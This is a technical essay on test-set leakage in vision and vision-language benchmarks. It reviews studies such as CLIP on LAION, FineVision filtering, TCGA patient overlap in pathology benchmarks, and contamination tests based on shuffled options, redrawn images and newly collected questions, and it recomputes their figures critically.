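Suppose a share p of the test images has a match in the training data. If a model's accuracy is A on the whole benchmark, M on the matched images and C on the rest, then

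A − C = p(M − C)

The left side is how much the matched images add to the overall score. It is small when p is small, even if the model does far better on the matched images.

Ramos and colleagues measured these quantities for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, which was trained on LAION. They used zero-shot classification, in which the model isn't trained on ImageNet's labels. It compares an image with a caption for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and picks the most similar caption.

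| ImageNet validation images | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 54.18% |
| Identical image in LAION | 271 | 60.15% |
| Identical or near-identical image in LAION | 2,281 | 67.65% |
| No such image in LAION | 47,719 | 53.54% |
| Random sample | 2,281 | 54.84% |

The paper's own table gives 2,281 as the size of the clean set too, which must be a misprint. Only 47,719 clean images make the two accuracies average out to 54.18%:

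(2,281 × 67.65 + 47,719 × 53.54) / 50,000 = 54.18

OpenCLIP scored 14.11 points higher on the matched images than on the clean ones, but its overall score was only 0.64 points higher than its score on the clean images. Even if it had classified every matched image correctly, its overall score would have been only 2.1 points higher than its clean score.

An inflation of 0.64 points is too small to change anyone's view of how well OpenCLIP recognises objects, but it could reverse the ranking of two models whose scores differ by half a point if only one of them had trained on the matched images. Ramos and colleagues are most worried about such comparisons, because models trained on different web datasets will have different leakage rates.

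### Whether the matched images are simply easier

Ramos and colleagues take the 14-point gap as strong evidence that OpenCLIP benefited from training on leaked images. The random sample in the table rules out the small size of the set as the explanation, but the matched images might have scored higher because they are easier to recognise.

A test image is likely to have a close match in LAION if it shows a common object in a typical way, such as a product photographed against a plain background. LAION also contains many other pictures of such objects, so a model trained on it would probably recognise the test image even without the match.

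The results for identical images fit this explanation. Of the 2,281 matched images, 271 are identical and 2,010 are only near-identical. Accuracy on the near-identical images works out at about 68.7%. Memorisation should help most when the model has trained on exactly the same picture, yet accuracy on the identical images was 8.5 points lower. With only 271 images, the margin of error is about six points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the difference. Many of the near-identical images are also different photos of the same subject rather than copies.

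Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the similarity between a test image and its closest training image across the whole range, including well below the point where anyone would call the two copies. They tested a LAION-trained CLIP model on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. Accuracy was about 35% for sketches whose closest LAION image had a similarity of 0.38, and up to 69% for sketches with a near-duplicate in LAION.

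A better control would score a model that never trained on the matched images. If that model also did 14 points better on them, leakage would explain none of OpenCLIP's gap. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* ran this kind of control with BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model, and found a small gap for it too. For ImageNet, the control would need a model whose training data someone has searched as carefully as LAION.

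### Copies with a different label

Leakage can also lower a score. Ramos and colleagues tested two standard classifiers, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, which learn from ImageNet's training images and labels. Of the 789 validation images with an identical copy in the training split, 778 (98.61%) had a different label there. These are the results for ResNet-50, whose accuracy on all the validation images was 80.37%:

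| Match in ImageNet's training split | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical, same label | 11 | 100% |
| Identical, different label | 778 | 29.18% |
| Identical or near-identical, same label | 812 | 96.06% |
| Identical or near-identical, different label | 868 | 30.99% |

ImageNet gives each picture one label, even if it shows a desk, a keyboard and a mouse. The same photograph can therefore be labeled "desk" in one split and "mouse" in the other. ImageNet's builders may have removed duplicates within each class but not between classes, which would explain why so few identical copies share a label.

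The perfect score on the 11 identical images with the same label is weak evidence of memorisation, because a classifier that is right 80% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting all 11 right. The 96% score on 812 images is more reliable, but these images may also be easier than average.

The images with conflicting labels are better evidence. If both labels were equally reasonable and the model had never trained on the picture, it should choose the test label up to half the time. ResNet-50 did so for only 29% of the identical images. Subtracting the identical images from the last row leaves 90 that are only near-identical, and accuracy on those was about 47%. Memorising the training labels would produce this pattern if exact copies had the strongest effect. Difficulty could still explain part of it, since some pictures may fit three or four classes.

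Removing all 1,680 matched images raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.37% to 81.00% and ResNet-152's by 0.69 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect if leakage always inflated scores.

### Retrieving captions for Flickr30k images

Ramos and colleagues also tested whether OpenCLIP could find the right caption for a Flickr30k photograph among 31,783 captions. They drew 200 photographs at random from those with an identical image in LAION and 200 from those without one, ran the test, and repeated this ten times. The right caption ranked first for 45.6% of the photographs with an identical image and 36.0% of those without. When they included near-identical images, the figures were 34.9% and 33.1%, a difference well within the variation between samples.

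Here identical copies had the larger effect, the reverse of the ImageNet result. This may be because copied Flickr photographs still have some of their original descriptions next to them on the web, which would help a model match them to captions. Ramos and colleagues do not report what text came with the copies.

They also found that scores varied less between samples of leaked images, and suggest that the model's results were more stable because it had seen those images in training. The sampling seems a better explanation. Their overall rates imply that only about 230 Flickr30k photographs have an identical copy in LAION, so any two samples of 200 contain mostly the same photographs. Sampling 200 of 230 images should give a standard deviation of about 1.3 points even without memorisation, close to the 1.2 they report.

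### The audit in the original CLIP paper

Radford and colleagues looked at the matches for each of the 35 datasets in CLIP's audit and set a separate threshold for each dataset to keep false matches rare. They then compared CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on the test sets with and without the matched images.

Across the 35 datasets, the median overlap was 2.2% and the mean was 3.2%. Only seven datasets had a full-dataset accuracy more than 0.1 points above their clean accuracy, and only two of these differences were statistically significant after correcting for the number of datasets tested.

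The largest increase was 0.6 points, on the bird-identification dataset Birdsnap, where 12.1% of the images had a match. By the formula above, CLIP was about five points more accurate on the matched images than on the others. Country211 had the highest overlap, 21.5%, because its builders took its images from a Flickr collection that also supplied part of CLIP's training data. Its increase of 0.2 points corresponds to a gap of about one point.

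Some accuracy gaps between matched and clean images were much larger, up to about 20 points in either direction, but clearly had other causes. In the video dataset Kinetics-700, many matches were black frames between scenes. CLIP was about 20 points less accurate on the matched items because black frames show no action to recognise. In CIFAR-100, the pictures are so small that the detector matched different birds and planes with each other.

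Radford and colleagues could not measure how many copies the detector missed among 400 million images. Missed copies stay in the clean set, so if training on a copy helps, they raise the clean score and make the effect of leakage look smaller than it is.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the analysis by Radford and colleagues insufficiently rigorous because it assumes that the matched images come from the same distribution as the rest of the test set. The criticism is fair, although Radford and colleagues raised the problem themselves. The 2024 paper also suggests that leakage may partly explain CLIP's high accuracy on test sets that differ from ImageNet in style or viewpoint. A search of a small part of CLIP's training data found images similar to those in such test sets. Measuring how much these images affect accuracy requires removing them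 and retraining the model.

### Retraining CLIP without the most similar images

Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this with LAION. They used six test sets that share ImageNet's classes:

- ImageNet's validation set and ImageNet-V2, which resemble the training images.
- ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings.
- ImageNet-R, which contains artistic and other renditions.
- ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs chosen because a standard classifier gets them wrong.
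- ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and from unusual angles.

Classifiers trained on ImageNet do badly on sketches, while CLIP does fairly well. CLIP may have learned more general features, or the test may not really be new to it because its LAION training data contains many sketches. To distinguish between these explanations, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from LAION so that the rest were no more similar to each test set than ImageNet's training images are.

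The method sets a separate similarity limit for each test image, based on the closest ImageNet training image. If that image has a CLIP similarity of 0.7 to a test sketch, the method removes every LAION image with a similarity above 0.7 to the sketch. This removes far more than copies, because a different drawing of the same kind of animal can easily exceed the limit.

The researchers first removed duplicates within LAION, which cut it to about 200 million images and made repeated training practical. They then added ImageNet's training images, captioned with their class names, and trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the dataset. Each run took several days on eight A100 GPUs.

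| Test set | Images removed for this test set | Accuracy before | After removing them | After removing images for all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 377,340 | 68.66% | 68.62% | 68.05% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.70% | 59.84% | 58.61% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.21% | 44.78% | 44.12% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.90% | 69.48% | 67.88% |
| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 23.33% | 22.99% | 22.15% |
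| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 43.99% | 43.73% | 44.39% |

Accuracy fell by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 3.4 on ImageNet-R, and hardly changed on the other four test sets. The paper's text reports a fall on all six after the combined removal, but its table shows a small rise on ObjectNet. Changes of about a point on ObjectNet are probably noise, since accuracy there rose by 1.3 points when images similar to ImageNet-V2 were removed.

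The result mostly favours the explanation that CLIP learned general features. CLIP trained on the pruned data got 44.78% on the sketches, while earlier results for classifiers trained on ImageNet suggest that a model with its accuracy on ordinary photographs should get about 14%. The pruned LAION data still contained many sketches, though none closer to a test sketch than ImageNet's own images were, so the experiment doesn't show how CLIP would do if it had never trained on a sketch.

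It is also weak evidence about leakage in the sense of test images being copied in the training data. About 3% of the test sketches had near-duplicates in LAION. If accuracy on these was 69%, they would add about 0.6 points to the overall score, by the same formula as before. Removing 8.3 million similar images lowered the score by nine times as much. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from removing drawings that were useful training data, not from removing copies of test images.

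### Removing near images and removing far ones

In another experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from their 200-million-image version of LAION and retrained CLIP each time. The removed images were either the most similar to a test set, the least similar, or a random selection.

Removing the most similar images lowered accuracy much faster than removing random ones, while removing the least similar images did almost no harm. CLIP scored 62.12% on ImageNet's validation set after training on all 200 million images, and 62.79% with only the 100 million closest to that set. For the sketches, the same change raised accuracy from 48.61% to 50.21%.

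Mayilvahanan and colleagues checked whether the images near ImageNet helped only because they were better pictures with better captions. They tested the same models on handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, which look nothing like ImageNet. In several cases, removing the images near ImageNet improved accuracy, so they were useful for ImageNet in particular.

The images closest to a test set are also the most relevant ones to learn from, so removing them can lower the score even if none of them are copies. This is a problem for any experiment that measures leakage by removing flagged images and retraining. These removals were far larger than those of an ordinary filter, which has a much higher similarity threshold, but an ordinary filter could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

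In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) give an example of how much relevant images can help. They searched LAION-2B, a larger web dataset, for pictures that fitted the classes of five benchmarks, removed those that matched test images, and fine-tuned CLIP on the rest. With 139,000 retrieved pictures of aircraft, accuracy on a benchmark of aircraft models rose from 64.9% to 82.7%.

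They then also removed retrieved images that matched the benchmarks' training images. This removed an average of 1.9% of the data, ranging from none for a texture benchmark to 5.6% for ImageNet, and accuracy barely changed. They had already removed the matches to test images, so the 1.9% does not measure test-set leakage. For the aircraft, the additional filter removed only 0.2% of the images, so nearly all of the 17.8-point gain must have come from images that neither filter flagged as copies.

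### FineVision with and without flagged images

In the most direct test on vision-language models, Wiedmann and colleagues trained the same 460-million-parameter model on FineVision and on three earlier public collections: The Cauldron, LLaVA-OneVision and Cambrian-7M. They then removed every image that their SSCD filter matched to one of the 66 benchmarks and trained the model again on the remaining data. The scores are averages over 11 benchmarks, and the numbers of flagged images were calculated from the reported rates and dataset sizes.

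| Training data | Images | Share flagged | Images flagged | Score on full data | Drop after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cauldron | 2.0 million | 3.05% | about 61,000 | 38.9 | 2.8 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 2.5 million | 2.15% | about 54,000 | 35.9 | 2.7 points |
| Cambrian-7M | 5.4 million | 2.29% | about 124,000 | 44.6 | 3.7 points |
| FineVision | 17.3 million | 1.02% | about 176,000 | 49.6 | 1.6 points |

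These drops are much larger than the effects on CLIP, plausibly because the training data for these models consists largely of questions and answers. A flagged image may come with something close to a test question, while a web photograph with a vague caption provides much less information about the test.

FineVision has the lowest share of flagged images and the smallest drop in score, but among the other datasets the drop doesn't rise with the share. The Cauldron has the highest share, but Cambrian-7M's share is a quarter lower and its score dropped by almost a point more. The number of flagged images doesn't predict the drop either, since FineVision has the most.

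There is little reason to expect the share of flagged images to track changes in scores closely. A chart from one of the 11 scored benchmarks adds as much to that share as a photograph from one of the other 55. Repeated copies of one test image each add to the share, which also doesn't reflect whether the accompanying text gives away an answer. Two datasets with the same share could therefore expose very different numbers of test answers.

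The larger weakness is that Wiedmann and colleagues report no control run in which they removed the same number of equally relevant images that had not leaked. Their filter is known to flag different charts made from the same template. Such charts are useful training data for a chart benchmark, so some of the drop may come from losing them. In a separate experiment, they filtered FineVision by the quality of its questions and answers, and the model did best with the full dataset, so removing data can lower scores for reasons unrelated to leakage.

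In *12-in-1*, removing about 11% of the training data lowered scores by only 0.22 points with no leakage involved, so removing 1% to 3% seems unlikely to lower them by three points by itself. But the *12-in-1* removals did not target the images most similar to each task's own test set, which are the ones most likely to matter. I think leakage probably caused a good part of the FineVision drops, though the experiment can't show how much.

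Leakage doesn't explain why FineVision beat the other collections. It still came first after the removal, and its lead over Cambrian-7M grew from 5.0 to 7.1 points.

Wiedmann and colleagues released FineVision unfiltered. If the result carries over to other models, training on the dataset as released should give scores about 1.6 points higher than training on the filtered version. Anyone comparing a model trained on FineVision with another model needs to know which version its developer used.

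### Why subset comparison and retraining give different answers

A subset comparison scores one model on two groups of images to estimate how much including the matched images in the test raises its score. The training data stays the same, but the two groups may differ in difficulty.

Retraining lets us compare the original model with one trained on the filtered data, using the same test images for both. This estimates what the score would have been if the developer had used the filter. Differences in difficulty between images don't affect the comparison, but the second model has also lost some relevant training data, and two training runs can differ by chance.

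The methods also measure different effects. If a model learns from a leaked diagram how to read others of the same type, its accuracy rises on both the matched and the clean images. A subset comparison misses this shared improvement, whereas retraining without the leaked images includes it in the drop in accuracy. Whether the improvement should count as inflation is debatable, because the model has become better at reading diagrams.

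Radford and colleagues chose the subset comparison because removing matches before training would require a list of every benchmark that anyone will later use, and another expensive training run for each new one. They cite Kolesnikov and colleagues, who tried both approaches on large image classifiers and found little difference between the results. That finding may not hold for models trained on questions and answers.

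Combining the methods would separate some of these effects. A developer would train one model with the flagged images and one without, then score both on the matched and the clean test items. For example, removing the images might lower accuracy from 70% to 60% on the matched items and from 50% to 48% on the clean ones. The two-point fall on the clean items is a rough measure of the effect of having less training data, so the other eight points of the fall on the matched items are specific to them. If the matched items make up 5% of the benchmark, those eight points account for 0.4 points of the overall score.

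Even this may overstate the effect of leakage, because relevant training images probably help most on the test items they resemble. A third training run could check for that by leaving out the same number of images from just below the similarity threshold. Those images resemble the test images almost as closely, but fewer of them should be copies. The extra run would be affordable for a model as small as the one in the FineVision experiments, which took about 20 hours to train on 32 H100 graphics cards, but hard to justify for a large commercial model.

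## Leakage that image similarity cannot find

Lowering the threshold τ would catch more altered copies. But no threshold helps when the training data contains a different picture of the same patient, or when the model learned the test questions before anyone ran the filter.

### The same patient or hospital in different pictures

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin, stained slices of tissue, which scanners turn into very large images called whole-slide images. Many datasets of these images come from one public archive, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA). Each TCGA slide has a barcode that identifies the slide, the patient and the institution that supplied the tissue. Two slides from one patient are not copies, because they show different slices, but they show the same disease, usually with the same staining and scanner. A model that has trained on one slide and its diagnosis might answer questions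 about the other by recognising the patient.

*Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* matched the barcodes of eight training sets against those of four TCGA benchmarks, which requires no encoder or threshold. These are some of the results:

| Training set | Benchmark | Benchmark patients also in training | Benchmark hospitals also in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WSI-Bench, training split | WSI-VQA, test split | 100% | 100% |
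| SlideInstruction++ | WSI-VQA, test split | 66.3% | 94.7% |
| WSI-VQA, training split | WSI-VQA, test split | 0% | 100% |
| SlideInstruction++ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 85.5% |
| SlideInstruction+ | SlideBench-VQA-TCGA | 0% | 11.0% |

Some of the shared patients may have the same slide in both datasets, which an image filter could find. Within WSI-Bench itself, 83.1% of test patients also appear in the training split. WSI-VQA keeps patients separate between its splits, but every hospital in its test split also supplied training slides.

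Having training and test slides from the same hospital is a problem if the score is supposed to predict how a model will do at a new hospital. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so if most of one hospital's slides showed the same cancer, a model could guess the diagnosis from the colour of the stain. This isn't test-set leakage in the narrow sense, because no test slide has to be in the training data.

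The audit also checked whether encoders pick up these connections. It embedded 6,756 slides with two pathology encoders: CONCH, which embeds small patches that the audit then averaged, and TITAN, which embeds whole slides. The average cosine similarities were:

| Pair of slides | CONCH | TITAN |
|---|---|---|
| Different hospitals | 0.664 | 0.233 |
| Same hospital, different patients | 0.847 | 0.739 |
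| Same patient | 0.936 | 0.902 |

With either encoder, a filter with a similarity threshold of 0.95 would miss the average pair from the same patient. A lower threshold would catch more of these pairs but would probably also flag many slides from other patients at the same hospital.

A linear classifier using the embeddings distinguished hospitals with an average area under the ROC curve of 0.955 for CONCH and 0.980 for TITAN. It also identified the correct patient for 14.0% and 20.3% of slides, respectively, which is 45 and 65 times the rate expected by chance. Pathology models normally keep their encoder fixed while they learn to answer questions, so this information reaches the language model, although these results don't prove that the language model uses it.

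To look for an effect on scores, the audit ran WSI-LLaVA, a model trained on WSI-Bench, on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA. It compared the model's accuracy on patients in the training data with its accuracy on the other patients. The numbers of test items are in brackets.

| Subset | Patients in training | Other patients | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy questions | 71.8% (78) | 64.3% (14) | 7.5 points |
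| Endometrial cancer | 67.4% (190) | 61.1% (36) | 6.3 points |
| Endometrial and colon cancer | 65.9% (325) | 62.1% (58) | 3.8 points |
| Diagnosis questions | 64.8% (233) | 61.4% (44) | 3.4 points |

Every gap is smaller than its standard error. In the microscopy row, the model got nine of the 14 items from the other patients right, and one more correct answer would have almost closed the gap. The four subsets also overlap, because the endometrial items are counted again in the row below and the question types each include items from several cancers. The audit nevertheless treats the subsets as "independent" and relies on their gaps all having the same sign. Inflation is plausible, but these numbers don't establish it.

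Published scores don't show whether patient overlap raises results either. MLLM-HWSI has the highest score on SlideBench-VQA-TCGA, 89.6%, and its training data includes 92.3% of the benchmark's patients. However, SlideChat scored 81.2% with no known patient overlap, and PathGen-LLaVA scored only 46.5% with 94.3% overlap. Older work on ordinary classifiers provides better evidence. According to the audit, Bussola and colleagues found that accuracy could rise by up to 41 points when pieces of one patient's slides were in both the training and validation data.

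Keeping each hospital entirely on one side of the split would prevent both problems, but it requires the identifiers. The audit would miss any slide that someone had re-exported without its barcode.

Radiology has a milder version of the same problem. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* audited four open models on three benchmarks (SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD). For SLAKE, where nearly all the manually checked matches were scans of other patients, it compared the probability the models gave to correct answers on the 247 questions with flagged images and on the other 814. The difference ranged from −0.22 to +0.27 nats (units of log-probability) per token across models, and was +0.03 for BLIP-2, which has no known medical training. Similar scans of other patients in a training corpus gave the models no consistent advantage.

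### Exposure in earlier training stages

Most vision-language models start from a language model and an image encoder that were trained separately. DatologyAI, for example, built its models from Qwen3 language models and the SigLIP 2 encoder, then trained them on filtered image-text data. *20/20 Vision Language Models* acknowledges that the filter can't remove anything the language model memorised in pretraining. If Qwen3 had memorised a benchmark's questions and answers from a web page, it could still reproduce them after DatologyAI deleted every matching image.

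Likewise, if the encoder, SigLIP 2, trained on a web copy of a test photograph, filtering the later data doesn't undo that training. This is probably less serious than a language model training on the answers. In the OpenCLIP experiment, the matched test images raised the overall ImageNet score by less than a point.

Song and colleagues looked for earlier exposure by giving language models MMStar questions without the pictures. Since the questions are supposed to require the pictures, a correct answer might come from memory. The researchers instructed the models to reply "I don't know" if they couldn't answer. LLaMA2-7B, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, got 25.6% right, Qwen-7B got 13.2% and Yi-6B got 3.4%.

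Song and colleagues conclude that all the language models had some contamination, but guessing could explain these results. MMStar's questions have four options, so a model that always guesses should get about 25%. LLaMA2-7B may have guessed despite the instruction to decline when unsure, while Yi-6B may have followed it. To separate memory from guessing, we would at least need to know how often each model declined to answer.

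### Redrawn and reworded questions

Suppose a benchmark contains a bar chart and a long question about its numbers. Someone plots the same numbers as a line chart in other colours and publishes it with the original question and answer. The two charts may have quite different embeddings, but a model that trains on the new one learns the answer to the test question. Republishing a geometry problem with a redrawn diagram has the same effect.

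DatologyAI's joint rule keeps any training item whose text matches a test item but whose image doesn't. This makes sense for template questions about charts, but less sense for a long, distinctive problem that appears with its answer. A separate text-only check for such problems would catch copies with redrawn images, as long as the wording had not changed much.

Park and colleagues tested what happens when the wording does change. They had GPT-4o rewrite the questions of two benchmarks so that they shared few word sequences with the originals, and trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on the rewritten questions with the original pictures. RealWorldQA, one of the benchmarks, asks about everyday scenes such as roads. These are the model's scores on the original questions after three passes with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model:

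| Training | MMStar | RealWorldQA |
|---|---|---|
| No test questions | 37.78% | 52.05% |
| Reworded test questions | 62.22% | 59.09% |
| Original test questions | 54.34% | 79.55% |

Rewording removed much of the benefit on RealWorldQA and none of it on MMStar. An image-only filter would catch the reworded training items because their pictures are unchanged, but a joint filter that compares word sequences would probably keep them. Both filters could miss items whose pictures were also redrawn, though the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain from training on those.

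### Training data that nobody outside can search

Every filter needs access to the training images, and many companies don't release theirs. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* could not find overlap for models whose training data was undisclosed or lacked barcodes, so it describes its figures as a lower bound. Readers who take "no overlap found" to mean "no overlap" will rate a model with undisclosed training data as cleaner than one with public data.

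Benchmark builders have the same difficulty. *MultivationBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about motivation in visual stories, notes that nobody can fully rule out contamination without access to private training sets. It instead compared models' performance on original and reworded text. Models did worse on reworded items based on the dataset MovieBench (a gap of −0.07), which the paper interprets as a limited sign of contamination. But they did better on reworded items based on another dataset, StoryReasoning (+0.06). Memorisation can't explain better performance on new wording, so a gap of this size may just be noise.

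### Testing the model with shuffled options and reworded captions

Rewording is one of several tests that only require running the trained model. The tester changes a benchmark in a way that shouldn't matter to a model that can do the task, then checks whether the score falls.

In 2024, Song and colleagues published MM-Detect, an early set of such tests for vision-language models. Both tests change the text and keep the image the same. For multiple-choice questions, MM-Detect shuffles the options so that the correct one moves to a new position. A model that has memorised "the answer is B" will get the question wrong. For captions, it translates the text into Chinese and back to change the wording, hides key words in both the original and the reworded caption, and has the model fill them in. A model that trained on the original caption should do better on that version.

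They checked the method on their LLaVA models with ScienceQA test questions in the fine-tuning data, which they had inserted at different points:

| Position of the test questions | Original options | Shuffled options | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 61.4% | 61.5% | about 0 |
| Early | 71.5% | 68.1% | −3.4 points |
| Middle | 69.4% | 67.3% | −2.1 points |
| Late | 70.2% | 66.9% | −3.3 points |

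The caption test gave similar results on NoCaps, a captioning benchmark. The score fell by 0.9 points for the clean model and by 3.4 to 6.1 points for the contaminated ones.

Even when the training data contained every test question, about two-thirds of the nine-point gain remained after the answer options were shuffled. The models had therefore learned more than the positions of the answers, and the drop in score after shuffling greatly understates how much leakage had raised the score.

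MM-Detect classifies a drop of at least 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions as severe and one of at least 0.2 points as minor. On the 1,340 ScienceQA questions, 0.2 points is fewer than three answers, so chance alone could easily produce a "minor" drop. The severe cut-off is the average drop in the three contaminated runs, and the run with test questions in the middle falls below that cut-off.

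Song and colleagues acknowledge that the test also fails if the developer shuffled the options during training. Park and colleagues tried option shuffling as a way to detect contamination in models they had deliberately contaminated, and did not find it reliable.

Contamination tests can also flag a model that trained only on a benchmark's training split, which is usually allowed. When Song and colleagues added 2,000 ScienceQA training questions and no test questions, the score rose from 61.4% to 64.3%, and the shuffling test reported minor contamination. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) evaluated several detection methods on 25 open text models, and none reliably identified which split of a benchmark a model had trained on.

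### Testing whether the model knows the order of the questions

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* tested for leakage by changing only the order of a benchmark's examples. A model trained on the benchmark file in its published order may give the whole set a higher probability in that order than in others. The study compared the published order with 10,000 random ones. The p-value is roughly the share of random orders to which the model gives at least as high a probability as the published one.

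The test gave a positive result for all five medical and general models on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, a set of medical questions, with p-values from 0.0001 to 0.0028. The p-value for BLIP-2, the comparison model, was 1.000. On the three main benchmarks, the only positive result that passed the study's checks was for Qwen2.5-VL on SLAKE (p = 0.0005). LLaVA-OneVision also gave a positive result on PathVQA, but so did BLIP-2. PathVQA's file seems to group questions by source slide, which could favour the published order even for a model that has never seen it.

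The OmniMedVQA result is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, the public copy contains only a training split, so developers may have trained on it without breaking any rule. Second, BLIP-2 isn't an ideal baseline. Its p-value of 1.000 means that practically every random order scored at least as high as the published one, whereas a model unaffected by the order should be equally likely to get any p-value between 0 and 1. This suggests that the order affects BLIP-2 too, in the opposite direction.

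Two other tests in the study failed outright. Both used Min-K%++, a score that is high when a model assigns relatively high probability to even the least predictable words of a text. One compared each model's scores with the median of the others, and the other checked whether the same questions were unusually easy for two models. On SLAKE, CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision had exactly the same 25 easiest questions, but so did BLIP-2, which the researchers added later. The match was weak evidence of shared training data because most of these questions had short answers, such as "yes" or the name of an organ, which were easy for several models regardless of what they had trained on.

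### Testing the model with redrawn pictures

Park and colleagues made their redrawn pictures, such as the altered speed-limit sign, to test for contamination. After they discarded the unclear pictures, 440 of RealWorldQA's 765 questions and 495 of MMStar's 1,500 remained.

The rule is simple: if a model scores lower on the redrawn questions than on the originals, the test flags it as contaminated. The redrawn questions are usually no harder, so a clean model should do at least as well on them. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on RealWorldQA:

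| Exposure to the test questions | Original | Redrawn | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.05% | 56.36% | +4.31 points |
| One pass, ordinary fine-tuning | 56.36% | 52.95% | −3.41 points |
| Three passes, ordinary fine-tuning | 70.68% | 51.82% | −18.86 points |
| Three passes, LoRA | 79.55% | 44.77% | −34.78 points |
| One pass, mixed with 665,000 other items | 51.82% | 50.00% | −1.82 points |

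The test works well after heavy exposure. It also worked on NaturalBench, which pairs real photographs that need different answers to the same question. After three passes of ordinary fine-tuning on one photograph from each pair, the model scored 98.63% on the photographs it had trained on and 53.05% on their partners. The clean model scored about 66% on both.

The last row of the table is the most realistic case and the least convincing. A drop of 1.82 points is eight questions out of 440, which could be chance. The clean model gained 19 questions, so the two models' changes differ by 27 questions, but outsiders usually don't have a clean model for comparison. The test also flagged the leaked model even though the leak hadn't raised its original score, which was slightly below the clean model's.

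The rule could miss contamination when the redrawn questions are much easier than the originals. On MMStar, the clean LLaVA model scored 31.51 points higher on the redrawn questions. A partly contaminated model could gain 30 points less than that and still pass, although every model that Park and colleagues contaminated with MMStar scored lower on the redrawn questions than on the originals.

Sometimes the new picture differs too much from the old one to trigger the memorised answer. Park and colleagues found large visual changes in 8 of the 440 RealWorldQA pictures and 17 of the 495 MMStar pictures. The test also requires questions that can't be answered without the picture, and image generators still had trouble with small text and complex geometry. The test is therefore hard to apply to charts and documents, where similarity filters also make many of their mistakes.

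Cost is a minor obstacle. The written descriptions that guide the image generator cost less than $1.50 per 1,000 pictures, and having the reasoning model o3 check the results costs less than $2 per 1,000. Each picture takes 15 to 20 seconds to generate. On RealWorldQA, o3 kept 294 questions, and people had also kept 253 of them.

### Newly collected benchmarks

Another option is to replace the test. A model can't have memorised questions that were written after its training ended. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *MMBench-Live*, automated this for MMBench, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions about images. The system works as follows:

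1. A model describes what each MMBench task tests and what its pictures usually look like.
2. The system searches for recent pictures that fit. It limits Google image searches to uploads from the past year and also collects new uploads from Flickr.
3. Another model checks the top ten results of each search. If fewer than seven fit the task, the system rewrites the search, with at most three attempts.
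4. Models write a question, an answer and a list of steps for checking the answer.
5. Software tools carry out the steps, such as detecting objects or reading text. A language model that can't see the picture answers from the tools' output, and the system keeps the question only if the two answers agree.

An update produces about 5,900 questions in one to two hours for around $30. In a manual check, 96.06% of the sampled answers were correct, which implies about 230 wrong answers in the full set.

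New questions can still use old pictures, because people often repost old images and the upload date may be much later than the date of the photograph. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that models may remember common objects and scenes. One of their example questions is about identifying the landmark in a photograph of the Louvre's glass pyramid, and any large model has trained on many pictures of it. A developer with access to the training data would still have reason to run a similarity filter on the new pictures.

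Liu and colleagues tested for memorisation by measuring how much Qwen2.5-VL's confidence in its answers fell when they reworded the questions. The average fall was 0.0118 on MMBench and 0.0060 on the new version, both statistically significant. But Qwen2.5-VL can't have memorised the new questions, because it came out before GPT-5 Mini, which helped write them. The fall on the new version must therefore have another cause, perhaps slightly awkward rewording, and the same cause could account for about half of the fall on MMBench.

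The main disadvantage is that scores on different versions aren't comparable. Liu and colleagues tried to keep the mix of tasks and picture types the same, but the content still changed. For example, the questions about spatial relations used 18 kinds of answers in MMBench and 36 in the new version. Across six models, the rank correlation between average scores on the two versions was 0.83, the value that would result if the first and second models swapped places, as did the third and fourth and the fifth and sixth. For scores on individual tasks, the correlation was only 0.43.

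The ranking also depends on which models build the benchmark. In the main version, Qwen2.5-VL came first with 83.10% and Qwen3-VL came third with 80.41%. Liu and colleagues then built another version, using Qwen models instead of GPT-5 Mini to describe the tasks and collect the pictures. In that version, Qwen3-VL came first with 82.45% and Qwen2.5-VL fell to third with 79.97%. A difference of two or three points between models can therefore come from how the benchmark was built, even if neither model has seen the questions. To compare a new model with an older one, a developer would have to run both on the same version.
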